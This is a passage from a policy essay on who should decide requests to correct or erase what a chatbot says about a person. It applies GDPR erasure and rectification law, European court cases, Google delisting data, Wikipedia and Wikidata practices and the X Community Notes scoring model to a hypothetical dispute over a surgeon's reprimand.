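A panel could hear Dr Keller and the patients' group together, which would not happen in most of the arrangements above. It would have no model to sell, and its published reasons would guide later decisions. Meta created a similar body, the Oversight Board, to rule on a small selection of disputes over posts on its platforms. No equivalent appears to exist for requests to change a chatbot's model, so the case for one rests on analogy.

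In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) argue that AI companies should hold a continuing dialogue with different sections of the public, in which people can discuss social and ethical questions and change their minds. But they doubt that deliberating over rules for a model's answers would, on its own, shift much power away from the companies. If a developer funds a panel and picks its cases, the developer keeps much of the control that the panel was supposed to remove. A panel would be more convincing if a levy on all developers funded it and no single company appointed its members.

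People whose cases the panel declined would be left with the developer's decision. A mistaken ruling by the panel could also do more damage than a reviewer's mistake, because staff would follow the published ruling in similar cases.

### A personal version for each user

Some requests can be settled separately for each user. Tan and Gong list users who dislike a model's behaviour for cultural or personal reasons among the possible requesters. If one user wants blunt answers about doctors and another wants tactful ones, storing each user's preference can satisfy both. Neither has to persuade the other or change the model for everyone else, and each can reverse their choice at any time.

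This works badly when the answer is about somebody else. A private version without the reprimand would help Dr Keller no more than a note in her own chatbot's memory. If her patients could each choose a version, she would have to live with the consequences of their choices without having any say in them. False claims would also be harder to notice, since nobody could assume that other people were reading the same answer. Cooper and Zafiroglu want companies to move away from fitting outputs to users' preferences and instead discuss the purpose of their models with the public. They are right when it comes to facts about other people, though the change seems unnecessary for tone and style.

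### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different kinds of claims in mind. noyb's examples are a wrong birthday and an invented murder, where the person described knows the truth and nobody benefits from the error. Wikipedia's editors mostly work on subjects such as elections and wars, over which no individual has special authority. The reprimand is about one woman but is also relevant to the safety of strangers, so each side can treat it as an example of the kind of claim it has in mind.

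The evidence is also divided between Dr Keller and the medical board, who hold the documents, and the developer, who holds the weights and the test results. Unlike a group of editors, which can only ask for the test results, a regulator can demand them.

Most of the candidates have a stake in the outcome. Dr Keller would benefit even from having the reprimand dated 2012 rather than 2014, because an older reprimand is easier to call outdated. The developer saves money if it does nothing or applies a crude filter. Requiring each party to declare its interest would help, but would not make Dr Keller or the developer neutral.

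Affected users are the hardest to bring in. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and analysed the site's feedback buttons. They found that the design encouraged quick, individual, one-way comments on performance and discouraged groups from commenting together. More than three quarters of the respondents were aged 18 to 34 and 63% were men, though the researchers recruited partly through technology forums, so the wider population of people who give feedback may differ. OpenAI did use reports of false answers, along with other data, to make GPT-4 invent less than GPT-3.5, but a patients' group can't use a thumbs-down to explain why a reprimand matters.

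### What 10,000 requests a month would take

Suppose a developer receives 10,000 requests a month and a reviewer spends 20 minutes on each. That comes to about 3,300 hours of work a month. If a full-time reviewer has 140 hours a month for casework, the developer needs roughly 24 reviewers.

Google's real workload was larger. It received 655,429 requests up to early 2018, an average of about 14,500 a month, which would occupy 35 people at the same pace. Each request covered between three and four web addresses on average, and if every address took 20 minutes, Google would have needed about 127 people. A large AI company could afford to employ either number, so the volume of requests is a poor reason for leaving everything to an automated system.

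If three panel members each spend two hours hearing a case, 10,000 cases a month would take 60,000 hours, the full working time of about 429 people, not counting time spent reading documents. Other participants would also need time to attend. A patients' group that wanted to attend just 1% of the hearings would spend 200 hours a month in them, more than one full-time employee could manage.

Hearings are therefore realistic in only some cases. If reviewers handled the routine requests and sent 2% to a panel, the 200 hearings would take 1,200 hours, or the work of about nine panel members. Whoever selects that 2% has a good deal of power. If only the developer could refer cases, it could keep embarrassing ones from the panel, so requesters and objectors should be able to refer them too.

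### Who would decide about Anna Keller

The three demands would go to different people, and sometimes end differently, under each arrangement.

| Decider | Deleting the surgeon's reprimand | Changing 2012 to 2014 | Keeping the novelist's answers intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person concerned | Dr Keller removes it | Dr Keller decides, and may prefer 2012 | The novelist controls only statements about herself |
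| Developer | Staff weigh privacy against patients' interests | Staff check the board's decision | Staff can test the answers before release |
| Regulator or court | Rules if Dr Keller challenges a refusal | Gives the group no hearing under data protection law | Acts if the chatbot says something false about her |
| Editors | Probably keep it if good sources report it | Follow the best source | Can object, but cannot test the weights |
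| AI system | Rules in minutes, under its owner's instructions | Gets it right if it finds and trusts the board's decision | May confuse the two women |
| Independent panel | Hears both sides and publishes reasons | Probably leaves it to staff | Can hear her before ruling on the surgeon |
| Personal version | Disappears only for users who choose that | Each reader keeps a preferred date | Stays as it is for her readers |

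The choice of who decides matters most for the request to delete the reprimand. Dr Keller would delete it and editors would probably keep it, while the developer, a regulator or a panel could go either way. The best arrangement for that request is for the developer's staff to decide first, a panel to hear any objection, and a court to hear any appeal. Anyone who can read the board's decision can settle the year of the reprimand, so the patients' group shouldn't have to wait for a hearing to get it corrected, and Dr Keller shouldn't be able to veto the correction. If the developer deletes the reprimand first, the chatbot's answers will no longer include the disputed date.

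How the developer carries out the ruling affects the novelist more than who makes it. A judge, a panel or a vote of editors could each order the reprimand's removal without knowing how the change would affect answers about her books. Only the developer can test for this before the new version reaches her readers, so whoever decides should require the developer to run the test and show the results.

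## Deciding whether true information about a person should be removed

To rule on Dr Keller's request, the developer's staff must decide whether patients' interest in knowing about the reprimand still justifies the harm to her. European courts and regulators developed a test for such decisions, mostly in disputes over search engines.

### How the test arose

The dispute behind the 2014 Google ruling began in 2010, when Mario Costeja González complained to Spain's data protection authority that a search for his name brought up two newspaper articles about the auction of his home over social security debts he had long since settled. He wanted the newspaper to remove the articles and Google to remove the links (Serdaroglu 2025, *From Search Engines to Large Language Models*). The authority rejected his complaint against the newspaper, which had published them lawfully, but upheld the one against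 Google. Google went to court, and the Spanish judges referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

The Court ruled that a search engine is a controller in its own right, so it may have to remove a link even when the newspaper published the page lawfully. Google's commercial interest was not enough to justify showing the articles. The Court gave more weight to the interests of search engine users, but held that the rights of the person named generally outweigh those too. Users' interests can prevail depending on the nature of the information, its sensitivity and the public's interest in it, which is greater when the person plays a role in public life. Costeja won because the information was old and held no significant public interest.

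The Court set this default for a mild remedy. The newspaper kept its articles, and people could still find them by searching for something other than Costeja's name.

### Grounds and exceptions

Article 17 of the GDPR later wrote the right into legislation. Its six grounds for erasure are:

- The controller no longer needs the data for its original purpose.
- The person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal basis.
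- The person successfully objects to the use of the data.
- The controller has processed the data unlawfully.
- A law requires the controller to erase the data.
- The controller collected the data while offering an online service to a child.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 5/2019 on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) explain how these grounds apply to search engines. People can rarely get a search result removed by withdrawing consent, because a search engine doesn't ask for their consent before it indexes pages about them. A developer that trains a model on web pages doesn't ask for consent either.

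The right to object is the most useful ground for someone in Dr Keller's position. When a controller relies on its legitimate interests to process personal data, Article 21 of the GDPR lets people object for reasons connected with their particular situation. The EDPB's examples include a search result that harms someone who is applying for jobs. The controller must then show compelling reasons to continue the processing, whereas before the GDPR the person had to show compelling reasons to stop it. If the controller offers no such reasons, the person wins without any further weighing of interests.

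The first ground can apply to outdated information. One of the EDPB's examples is information that the law requires someone to publish for a set number of years and that is still online after that period ends.

Even a request with a valid ground fails to the extent that the controller needs the data for one of five purposes: freedom of expression and information; a legal obligation or public task; public health; archiving, research or statistics; and legal claims. The EDPB considers most of these exceptions unsuited to search engines. For example, a law that requires a medical board to publish its decisions does not bind the search engine, though it does suggest that the public has an interest in those decisions. The research exception covers research that the search engine itself pursues, and a user's research counts only in the general weighing of interests.

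This usually leaves freedom of expression and information as the ground for refusing a request. A search engine can refuse on that ground if it shows that including the page in results for the person's name is strictly necessary to protect other people's freedom of information.

Formally, a decision-maker looks first for a ground for removal, then for an exception, and then weighs the competing interests. When someone objects, these steps largely merge, because the controller can cite an exception as its compelling reason for continuing, and the only way to judge that reason is to weigh the person's privacy against the public's interest in knowing.

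### What goes into the weighing

The factor that most often matters is the person's role in public life. European regulators usually consider that politicians, senior officials, business people and members of regulated professions have such a role. Surgeons belong to a regulated profession, which counts against removing information about Dr Keller. A good rule of thumb is to ask whether finding the information would protect people against improper professional conduct.

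What the information is about matters separately from the person's role. The EDPB considers delisting more justified when the information affects someone's privacy and has nothing to do with their work. Data about health, sexuality, religion or criminal convictions receive extra protection, because showing them to everyone who searches for the person's name is a more serious intrusion.

Age and accuracy both affect whether the information still gives a fair picture of the person. The EDPB favours delisting when a page presents something false as a verified fact, or when it reports a relatively minor offence from long ago that still harms the person. Harm strengthens a request, but a search engine can't require proof of harm.

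Journalistic purpose protects newspapers from removal requests more than it protects search engines. The European Court of Human Rights, which applies the European Convention on Human Rights and is not an EU court, has reasoned that publishing news is central to freedom of expression. It said a search engine mainly helps people find whatever information exists about a person and build a profile from it. A newspaper may therefore keep an article that Google has to delist.

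### Two doctors who went to court

But newspapers don't always win. In 1994 the Belgian daily *Le Soir* named a doctor, known in the later proceedings as G., who had caused a car accident while under the influence of alcohol, killing two people and injuring three. A court gave him a suspended two-year prison sentence in 2000, and in 2006 he obtained rehabilitation, a court order that ends the legal effects of a conviction. In 2008 *Le Soir* put its archive online for free. The article became the first Google result for his name, and he feared losing his job or his patients.

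G. asked the newspaper to remove the article or make it anonymous. *Le Soir* refused, and the Belgian courts ordered its publisher, Patrick Hurbain, to replace G.'s name with the letter X. Hurbain argued that this violated his freedom of expression. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed in *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023). The Grand Chamber's vote was 12 to 5 (Tomlinson, 2023, *Case Law, Strasbourg*).

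The majority considered seven factors: the nature of the information, the time that had passed, its present interest, the person's fame and later conduct, the harm, how easily people could find the article, and the effect on press freedom. G. was unknown to the public and had avoided the media. Nobody else had reported the accident, and his name added nothing to a debate on road safety. These points might have been weaker if G. had not been rehabilitated, but the Court held that rehabilitation alone would not have been enough.

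Four other judges joined Judge Ranzoni's dissent. Sixteen organisations represented by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 had urged the Court to protect archives, arguing that only substantial harm, beyond embarrassment, could justify altering a true report on a public matter. They also pointed out that an unknown person may later become a public figure and that an old report can acquire new meaning. The majority accepted some of these arguments. It called the integrity of press archives a guiding principle and required anyone who wants an archived article altered to substantiate a claim of serious harm.

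Hurbain also had a good practical objection. G. mainly complained about what people found when they searched for his name, and delisting the article from Google could have addressed that while leaving the archive intact. The Court replied that a person may sue a publisher without first asking a search engine to delist the page. Ni Chinneide's *Hurbain v Belgium* (2023) defends the outcome as a fair balance. Readers lost little, since the paper archive was untouched and *Le Soir* offered the original text to anyone who asked by email.

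A Dutch surgeon's case is closer to Dr Keller's. A disciplinary panel found her negligent in caring for a patient after an operation and struck her off the professional register, but an appeal changed the penalty to a conditional suspension. DutchNews' *Doctor given formal reprimand wins right to be ‘forgotten’ by Google* (2019) reports that the first Google results for her name led to an unofficial "blacklist" of doctors, which she called a digital pillory. Google and the Dutch data protection authority refused to help her.

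An Amsterdam court ruled in her favour in July 2018. UK Human Rights Blog's *Doctor's right to be forgotten* (2019) quotes her lawyer's prediction that the ruling would force Google to take down thousands of pages. But Google appealed and won. *Annotatie NJ 2022/259* (Dommering, 2022) reproduces the appeal court's reasons: the information was recent, factual, entirely about her work, and relevant to her present and future patients. The disciplinary ruling dated from 2016 and her probation had ended in 2018, but Dutch law kept the measure visible on the official register for another five years.

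The doctor had argued that patients could consult the register, so Google didn't need to show them the blacklist too. Google replied that hardly anyone uses the register, which nobody disputed. The court added that the published disciplinary rulings were anonymous, so they were hard to connect with a particular doctor. It also held against her that she actively sought publicity and had given too little evidence of substantial harm. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the decision in February 2022. According to the compliance company ComplyCloud, it found that the appeal court had correctly examined whether showing the results was strictly necessary.

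The two outcomes are compatible. G.'s offence had nothing to do with treating patients and took place sixteen years before he first wrote to the newspaper. The surgeon had harmed a patient's care, and the period for officially publishing the measure had not yet ended.

### What Google has granted and refused

Court rulings are rare compared with the decisions Google makes itself. In *Five years of the right to be forgotten*, Theo Bertram and colleagues at Google analysed every request the company had decided between May 2014 and May 2019. In that period, 502,648 requesters asked Google to delist 3,231,694 web addresses, and it delisted 44.5% of them. The median decision took 85 days in the first two months and six days after January 2017.

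From January 2016 reviewers also recorded who was asking and what the page contained. Google delisted 46.5% of the addresses submitted by private individuals, 77.2% of those from minors and 13.2% of those from politicians and officials. It refused every request from a company. The content of the page made an even larger difference:

| Content of the page | Addresses requested | Share delisted |
|---|---:|---:|
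| Personal information, such as a home address | 106,996 | 96.8% |
| Sensitive information, such as health or sexual orientation | 34,530 | 92.6% |
| Crime | 119,318 | 48.2% |
| Professional information | 331,693 | 20.7% |
| Professional wrongdoing | 115,438 | 19.5% |
| Political activity | 48,784 | 3.4% |

The figure for professional wrongdoing is the closest to Dr Keller's situation, and it suggests that she would probably lose. The match isn't exact, because Google defined the category by criminal convictions, acquittals and exonerations in a professional role, and the figure combines old cases with recent ones.

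The 1,000 most frequent requesters, about 0.2% of the total, accounted for 16.3% of the addresses and 23.4% of the delistings, slightly larger shares than Search Engine Land reported. One requester submitted 8,222 addresses, while 35% of requesters submitted only one. In a 2025 copy of its transparency page, Google attributes about 20% of the addresses, or 1.4 million, to 1% of requesters, which implies a total of roughly 7 million. The figure is dated January 2018, but Google had received only about 2.4 million addresses by early that year, so the date is probably outdated.

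Bertram and colleagues describe how Google applied the criteria to individual requests. One person had gone to prison for managing several companies despite a bankruptcy order. Google kept a government page about the case in its search results because of the page's source and its relevance to the person's profession. Google delisted nude images of a webcam performer who had since left the adult industry, because the images were sensitive and no longer relevant to the person's work.

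Requests to remove old information don't always succeed. Someone sentenced in 2006 to seven years for rape and sexual abuse, including of minors, asked Google through a social worker to remove five news articles. Google refused to remove four, citing the severity of the crime, the sentence and the time since it had ended, and asked for more information about the fifth.

In another case, a businessman convicted of benefit fraud sent Google documents that appeared to show he had been acquitted, and Google delisted 150 links. He later asked it to remove pages about a conviction for forging court documents about his acquittal. Reviewers then rechecked the documents he had sent, found that they were forged and restored all 150 links. Google could restore them because delisting had left the pages and its index intact.

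### Where a model differs from a search engine

A footnote to the EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026), the report on its survey of erasure requests, describes its search engine criteria as possibly relevant "to a certain extent" to other controllers. Criteria such as role in public life, sensitivity, age and harm mean much the same for a chatbot as for Google, but the effect of granting a request can be very different.

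Suppose Google delists a newspaper article about Dr Keller. A patient who searches for her name won't find it, but a journalist who searches for surgeons disciplined in 2012 can still find it. If a developer removes the reprimand from a model's weights, the model may be unable to tell either of them about it.

Some of the reasoning in the guidelines depends on this difference. The EDPB finds it hard to imagine a search engine needing the public health exception, partly because delisted information stays in the index and can still be found with other search terms. A developer that removes a fact from the weights can't promise that it will remain available. The exception would still need a basis in EU or national law, so a general appeal to patient safety would not be enough. But patients' interest in information deserves more weight when removal could make it unavailable whatever they ask.

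On the other hand, changing the weights leaves the medical board's decision and the newspaper's article intact. In that respect, the change is less drastic than the one in *Hurbain*. How much patients lose depends on whether they check other sources, and those who have never heard of the reprimand have little reason to.

The developer should therefore consider the possible remedies when deciding the request. For press archives, the European Court of Human Rights requires judges to choose the measure that best achieves the person's legitimate aim while restricting press freedom the least. The measures it lists include moving a link lower in search results, delisting it for searches on a name, adding a note and removing text. A chatbot could similarly leave the reprimand out of a general description of Dr Keller, or stop linking it to her name while still discussing the board's decisions. If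 one of these would end the harm, the reprimand doesn't need to be removed from the model entirely.

The form of a chatbot's answer strengthens her case. The Dutch appeal court thought the search results about the surgeon were not excessive, partly because they were a minor part of a page that also showed positive coverage. It also trusted readers to recognise from the website's name, design and language that the blacklist was unofficial. A model answering from its weights provides no list of pages to compare. It combines what it has learned into a few sentences, and a patient who reads about the reprimand in the second sentence can't tell whether the information came from a board, a newspaper or an unofficial blacklist.

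A chatbot that searches the web may display links, but it still selects what goes in the text. Unlike a list of links, it can also explain that the reprimand is old and that no complaint has followed. This would make the answer fairer, although Dr Keller could reasonably reply that the chatbot still tells every patient about the reprimand.

It is less obvious whether a developer should count as a publisher or a search engine. The EDPB's guidelines assume that search engines do not produce or present information, and a chatbot does both, which makes its developer more like a publisher. But no journalist researched the chatbot's answer about Dr Keller or took responsibility for it, and asking who she is produces the kind of profile that worried the European courts. The developer should therefore not receive the stronger protection that a newspaper has for its archive, although the public's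 interest in what the newspaper reported still counts.

### Applying the test to the reprimand

Dr Keller has a ground for erasure if she objects and explains that patients learn about the reprimand before they meet her. The developer then has to show a compelling reason for the model to keep mentioning it. The public health exception would apply only if a law supported it, and any duty the board has to publish its decisions would not bind the developer. The outcome depends on the public's freedom of information.

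The patients' group has a serious argument. Dr Keller is still a surgeon, the reprimand concerns her work, and the people who want to know about it may be about to have surgery with her. Google delisted fewer than one in five web addresses in the most similar category, and the Dutch surgeon lost for similar reasons.

But at the end of 2026 the reprimand is 12 or 14 years old, depending on whose date is right. The board let her keep practising, and she has had no complaints since. An answer that mentions the reprimand in its second sentence gives it far more prominence than it deserves after so long.

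The developer most needs to know whether the official register still shows the reprimand. If it does, the developer should refuse her request, because the authorities responsible for patient safety still want the public to see it. If the entry has expired, the developer should grant her request. Lawmakers or the board have decided how long patients need the warning, and a chatbot that repeats it indefinitely would give her what the Belgian courts called a "virtual criminal record". The patients' group may think the period too short, but it should take that up with the people who set it.

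If she wins, the developer should stop the chatbot from connecting the reprimand with her name. The developer does not have to remove the board's decision from answers to other questions.

Other facts could reverse the result even after the entry expired. The first complaint would become relevant again if she received a second of the same kind, campaigned to lead a surgeons' association, or advertised a spotless record. If the board had reprimanded her for conduct that killed a patient, the passage of time would count for much less. But if she had given up medicine, she would have a strong case for removal even with the entry still on the register, because she would have no future patients to warn.

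The disputed year would normally make little difference, but it could decide the case if the register kept entries public for only a fixed period. If that period were 13 years, a reprimand from 2012 would have disappeared in 2025, while one from 2014 would remain until 2027. The developer would then have to establish the correct year before ruling on her request.

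## Deciding whether a disputed fact should be corrected

Dr Keller and the patients' group agree that the medical board reprimanded her. They disagree about the year, which the chatbot gives as 2012 and the group gives as 2014. Weighing her privacy against the public's interest can't establish which year is correct. The developer has to decide who must produce evidence, and what the chatbot should say if that evidence is inconclusive.

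European judges, the editors of Wikipedia and Wikidata, and the social network X have all faced similar choices and decided them differently. The same dispute over a year can therefore end with one year listed, both listed, or no change.

### What a requester has to prove

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2022) set out the burden of proof in *TU and RE v Google*. Two managers of a group of investment companies had asked Google to delist articles criticising the group's investment model, which they said contained false claims. According to the CJEU's press release on the case, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2022), Google refused because the articles concerned the managers' professional lives and it did not know whether they were accurate. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked whether the managers should first have sought at least a provisional ruling against the publisher.

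The Court answered that they did not have to. Under its judgment, a request based on inaccuracy proceeds as follows:

1. The requester must show that the information is manifestly inaccurate, or that a more than minor part of it is.
2. The requester only has to supply evidence that they can reasonably be expected to find. A court decision is not necessary.
3. The search engine considers this evidence and all the circumstances. It does not have to look for missing facts or arrange a debate with the publisher.
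4. If the evidence makes the inaccuracy obvious, the search engine must delist the page. It must also do so if a court has found against the publisher, even provisionally.
5. If the inaccuracy is not obvious, the search engine may refuse. The requester can then go to a regulator or a court, and once the search engine knows of such proceedings, it must add a warning to the results.

Once someone proves a statement false, there is little need to weigh the competing interests, because the Court held that the right to inform people does not include a right to spread false information. The Court also distinguished facts from value judgments, which nobody can prove. Dr Keller could disprove a wrong year, but not a newspaper's opinion that she was careless.

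The CJEU excused search engines from investigating because it feared that they would routinely delist pages to avoid the work, making true articles hard to find. Its Advocate General, who advises the judges before they rule, had disagreed. He argued that a search engine should play an active role when someone disputes the truth of a page, and should hear the publisher's side quickly where possible.

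The Court's fear makes sense for Google, which hides a whole article when it delists a page over one false paragraph. A developer who changes a date from 2012 to 2014 hides nothing else, as long as the change doesn't affect other answers. The judgment also concerns erasure, whereas Article 16, on rectification, contains no exception for freedom of information. Article 18 lets people require a controller to restrict its use of their data while it verifies a fact they dispute. That provision would make little sense if controllers did not verify disputed facts.

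The burden of proof also rests on the assumption that somebody wrote the page and may have had grounds for it. When a model invents a claim, there is no author to ask for those grounds. Under that burden, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT described as a murderer, would have had to prove that he had not killed his sons.

### When the company writes the statement itself

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above its search results. One overview contained the false claim that a publishing house ran subscription scams under shifting names (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). The false summaries appeared when people searched for either of two Munich publishers and accepted autocomplete's suggestion to add the word "scam" (University of Technology Sydney [UTS],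 2026). The system had confused the publishers with other companies, according to So (2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

German courts had previously treated Google as only an indirect contributor to false statements in its search results. PPC Land (2026), a trade site on online marketing, gives three reasons why the Munich judges did not do so here: the overviews are worded differently from their sources, they made claims that appeared in none of those sources, and treating them as search results would leave the people they harm without a remedy. The court threatened Google with fines of up to 250,000 euros per violation. It also rejected Google's argument that people can "dig deeper and verify". The Decoder (2026) reported that Google repeated this argument afterwards. Security Management (2026) adds that the court denied the summaries free-speech protection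 because an algorithm had produced them.

Google said on 12 June that it would appeal and that the case was about "specific and narrow errors" (Foo (2026), in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*). The ruling is an interim injunction and may not last. An unsigned Aveliq article (2026) reports that a Berlin court took the opposite view of AI Overviews in early June, but this needs confirmation.

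The plaintiffs were companies, which have no rights under the GDPR, so the case does not interpret Article 16 or 17. Its reasoning still applies easily to chatbots. A chatbot that answers from its weights shows no search results, so its developer would find it hard to claim that the chatbot merely passes on other people's statements. If the ruling stands, developers in Germany will have good reason to check disputed facts themselves.

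### Published sources over personal knowledge

Wikipedia's verifiability policy puts the burden of proof on whoever adds or restores a disputed fact. That editor has to cite a reliable published source that directly supports it. An editor who is certain that something is true still can't add it without such a source. When reliable sources disagree, the article should present each position and give it due weight. Editors may not combine several sources to reach a conclusion that appears in none of them.

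A chatbot developer who followed this rule would have to find a source for 2012 or stop giving the year. That seems a fairer starting point than the Court's when the model may have made up the claim.

The rule can be hard on people who know the facts firsthand. In 2012 Wikipedia's article on the novel *The Human Stain* described the book as "allegedly inspired by the life of the writer Anatole Broyard". Philip Roth, who wrote the novel, called this false in *An Open Letter to Wikipedia* and estimated that he and Broyard had spent thirty minutes together in their lives. He had based the story on an incident involving his friend Melvin Tumin, a sociologist at Princeton. In 1985 Tumin asked whether two students who never came to class existed or were "spooks". The students turned out to be black, and the word was also a racial slur, so Tumin had to defend himself for months before the university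 cleared him. The novel's main character loses his career after asking the same question.

Roth's representative had already asked Wikipedia to delete the statement. An administrator acknowledged that an author is "the greatest authority on their own work" but replied that "we require secondary sources". *The New Yorker* published Roth's letter on 7 September, and by that afternoon editors had added his account to the Wikipedia article, as the Associated Press (2012) reported.

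The editors had a reasonable defence for what looks like a plain failure of the rules. *Open Letterer* (2012), a post on the blog The Longest Now, quotes a comment from the article's discussion page, which pointed out that the disputed passage was about the novel's reception and neutrally reported the opinion of the critic Michiko Kakutani. Roth was the authority on what had inspired him, but it was still true that a critic had seen Broyard in the book. An article could include both statements and attribute each to its source. A chatbot that compresses them into "*The Human Stain* is based on Anatole Broyard" loses the distinction the editors were relying on.

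Published sources make mistakes too. The Associated Press report, as carried by *The Washington Times*, misnamed Roth's friend as "Melvin Turin". Roth could also turn his own word into a published source by writing to a famous magazine, which few people can do. Dr Keller could put a statement on her website, but Wikipedia accepts people's statements about themselves only if they are not unduly self-serving. An earlier reprimand is better for her than a later one, so editors would probably want other evidence.

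### Stricter rules for living people

The May 2024 version of Wikipedia's policy on biographies of living persons also requires editors to remove contentious claims about a living person immediately, without waiting for a discussion, if they are unsourced or poorly sourced. Anyone who wants to restore such material has to show that it complies with the rules.

The policy also says that if independent reliable sources give different years of birth, the article must include every year that has a reliable source and note the discrepancy. Editors may not choose the one they think most likely. This rule covers only dates of birth, but the same approach would put both years of the reprimand in an article about Dr Keller.

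The policy tells editors not to support claims about a living person with court records or other public documents, so they would have trouble using the board's decision even though it is the best evidence. If a newspaper had covered the reprimand, editors might be able to cite the decision as a supplement, but they couldn't rely on it alone. The restriction has some value on a site where anonymous volunteers might add one Anna Keller's record to another's biography. A developer's staff have less need of it because they can ask the surgeon or the board whether they have the right person.

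The policy also warns editors about circular reporting, in which a publication repeats something from Wikipedia and editors then cite that publication as support. Likewise, if a doctor-review site copied 2012 from the chatbot, the developer could later mistake the site for independent confirmation.

People who are not well known also have some say over whether Wikipedia has an article about them. If such a person asks for deletion and the editors who discuss it reach no rough consensus, whoever closes the discussion may delete the article. A clear consensus to keep the article overrides the request. Dr Keller might well qualify under this rule. Famous people cannot use it, and a well-documented incident stays in their biographies even if they dislike any mention of it.

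### Disputes that nobody closes

These rules work only if somebody applies them. When editors can't agree on an article's discussion page, any of them can open a Request for Comment, which invites the wider community to join in. An uninvolved editor, usually an experienced one, may then close the discussion with a written decision. A bot removes the notice after 30 days, whether or not anyone has closed the discussion.

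For *rfc.sql* (2018), Im and three colleagues collected 7,316 of these requests, made on English Wikipedia from 2011 to 2017, and interviewed ten editors who often close them. MIT News' *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved* reports that editors formally closed about 57%. In roughly another 10%, the participants reached clear enough agreement without a formal decision. The other 33% went stale, meaning the notice expired without either kind of resolution.

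The researchers found several causes, including unclear or deliberately biased opening questions, quarrels so long that nobody wanted to read them, and subjects too obscure to interest outsiders. The sample includes arguments over Wikipedia's own policies, so it doesn't show that a third of factual disputes stay open. Still, the year of one surgeon's reprimand is a very obscure subject, and a dispute over it could stay open too. If nobody closes the discussion, the article may keep whichever year it had when people lost interest, or the year preferred by the editor most willing to continue an edit war.

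Im and colleagues also trained a model to predict which requests would go stale. Its predictions were correct 75.3% of the time, and nearly as accurate one week after a request opened. A developer that let users discuss disputed facts could assign a staff member to any discussion that nobody had joined after a week.

### Keeping both years on file

Wikidata lets its editors record more than one value for the same fact. Each statement can have references to its sources and "qualifiers", which add details such as an end date. An entry on Dr Keller could give both 2012 and 2014, citing a different newspaper for each. *On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata cultural heritage records*, a 2024 journal article, supports this approach because so many facts are disputed or uncertain that universal agreement is an unrealistic goal.

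Editors can then give each statement one of the three ranks described in Wikidata's *Help:Ranking*. The default is "normal". If the community reaches a consensus on one value, Wikidata's guidance on statements tells editors to mark it "preferred". They can mark a wrong value "deprecated" and attach a reason, and the value stays on the page. For example, the entry for the neuroscientist Karl Zilles contains two ORCID numbers, which identify researchers. According to Wikidata's guidance on deprecation, editors deprecated one because it had been withdrawn. If a fact used to be true, such as a former marriage, editors add an end date instead of deprecating it.

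The ranks affect what other software receives. A discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, where developers and volunteers track software problems, describes a "best rank" search. It returns preferred statements if there are any, otherwise normal ones, and never deprecated ones. If both years had normal rank, a program that looked up Dr Keller would receive both. Once editors marked 2014 as preferred, it would receive only 2014. Anyone who later proposed 2012 again could see that editors had already considered it.

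Qualifiers are useful when two claims only seem to conflict. The board might have reprimanded Dr Keller in 2012 and dismissed her appeal in 2014, in which case each side has remembered a real date. Editors could keep both years and label each with the event that happened then.

The ranking system depends on people understanding it. One experienced editor complained on Wikimedia Phabricator that most new users don't notice the ranks, so they delete wrong values instead of deprecating them, and sometimes delete values that another editor has already deprecated. The editor also often had to explain to people why Wikipedia was displaying the wrong statement.

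A language model's weights have no field for a fact's rank or reference. If its training data mention 2012 much more often than 2014, the model will probably output 2012 without indicating that the year is disputed. But a developer can keep a table of disputed facts outside the weights and have the chatbot look up Dr Keller's entry before it answers.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

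X settles disputes through its Community Notes programme, in which volunteers write short notes that add context to posts and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to the public if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. Almost anyone can apply to join, but new members must rate notes before they can write them. *Community Notes* (2025) reports that they first need a score of five, which they earn by helping to reach verdicts on notes. Meta has modelled its own programme on X's.

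A simple majority decided until 28 February 2022, when X replaced it with a statistical model. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) gives the formula that the model uses to predict how a particular rater will judge a particular note:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the overall mean, which reflects how readily people rate notes as helpful. The rater term iᵤ is higher for generous raters, and the note term iₙ is higher for notes that people find helpful regardless of their views. The rater's viewpoint score is fᵤ and the note's is fₙ. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that the product of these scores is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

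The software infers viewpoints from people's ratings, without being told what the sides are. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) says it codes "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It then searches for the terms and viewpoint scores that best reproduce those ratings. Approval that a shared viewpoint can explain is captured by the product of the rater's and note's viewpoint scores, so it doesn't raise the note term. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), X publishes a note if its note term is at least 0.40, its viewpoint score is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks.

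Suppose somebody posts on X that the board reprimanded Dr Keller in 2012. Note A gives the year as 2014 and links to the board's decision. Note B is a claim that hospitals always protect bad surgeons. Nine of the ten raters distrust hospitals and have a viewpoint score of +1, while the tenth has a score of −1. The overall mean is 0.3, and every rater is equally generous, with a rater term of 0. The software gives note A a note term of 0.5 and a viewpoint score of 0, and note B a note term of 0.2 and a viewpoint score of 0.4.

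| | Note A: the year was 2014 | Note B: hospitals protect bad surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted rating from a +1 rater | 0.3 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.8 | 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.9 |
| Predicted rating from a −1 rater | 0.3 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.8 | 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.1 |
| Average across all raters | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Note term | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Does X show it? | Yes | No |

Note B has the higher average because most of the raters share its view. X shows note A, which both sides found helpful.

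*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) compares English-language notes from the eight months before X switched systems with those from the seven months after, and concludes that the switch reduced polarization. The comparison can't rule out other causes, because the subjects in the news changed too. For example, Russia invaded Ukraine four days before the switch.

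### Few notes, and late

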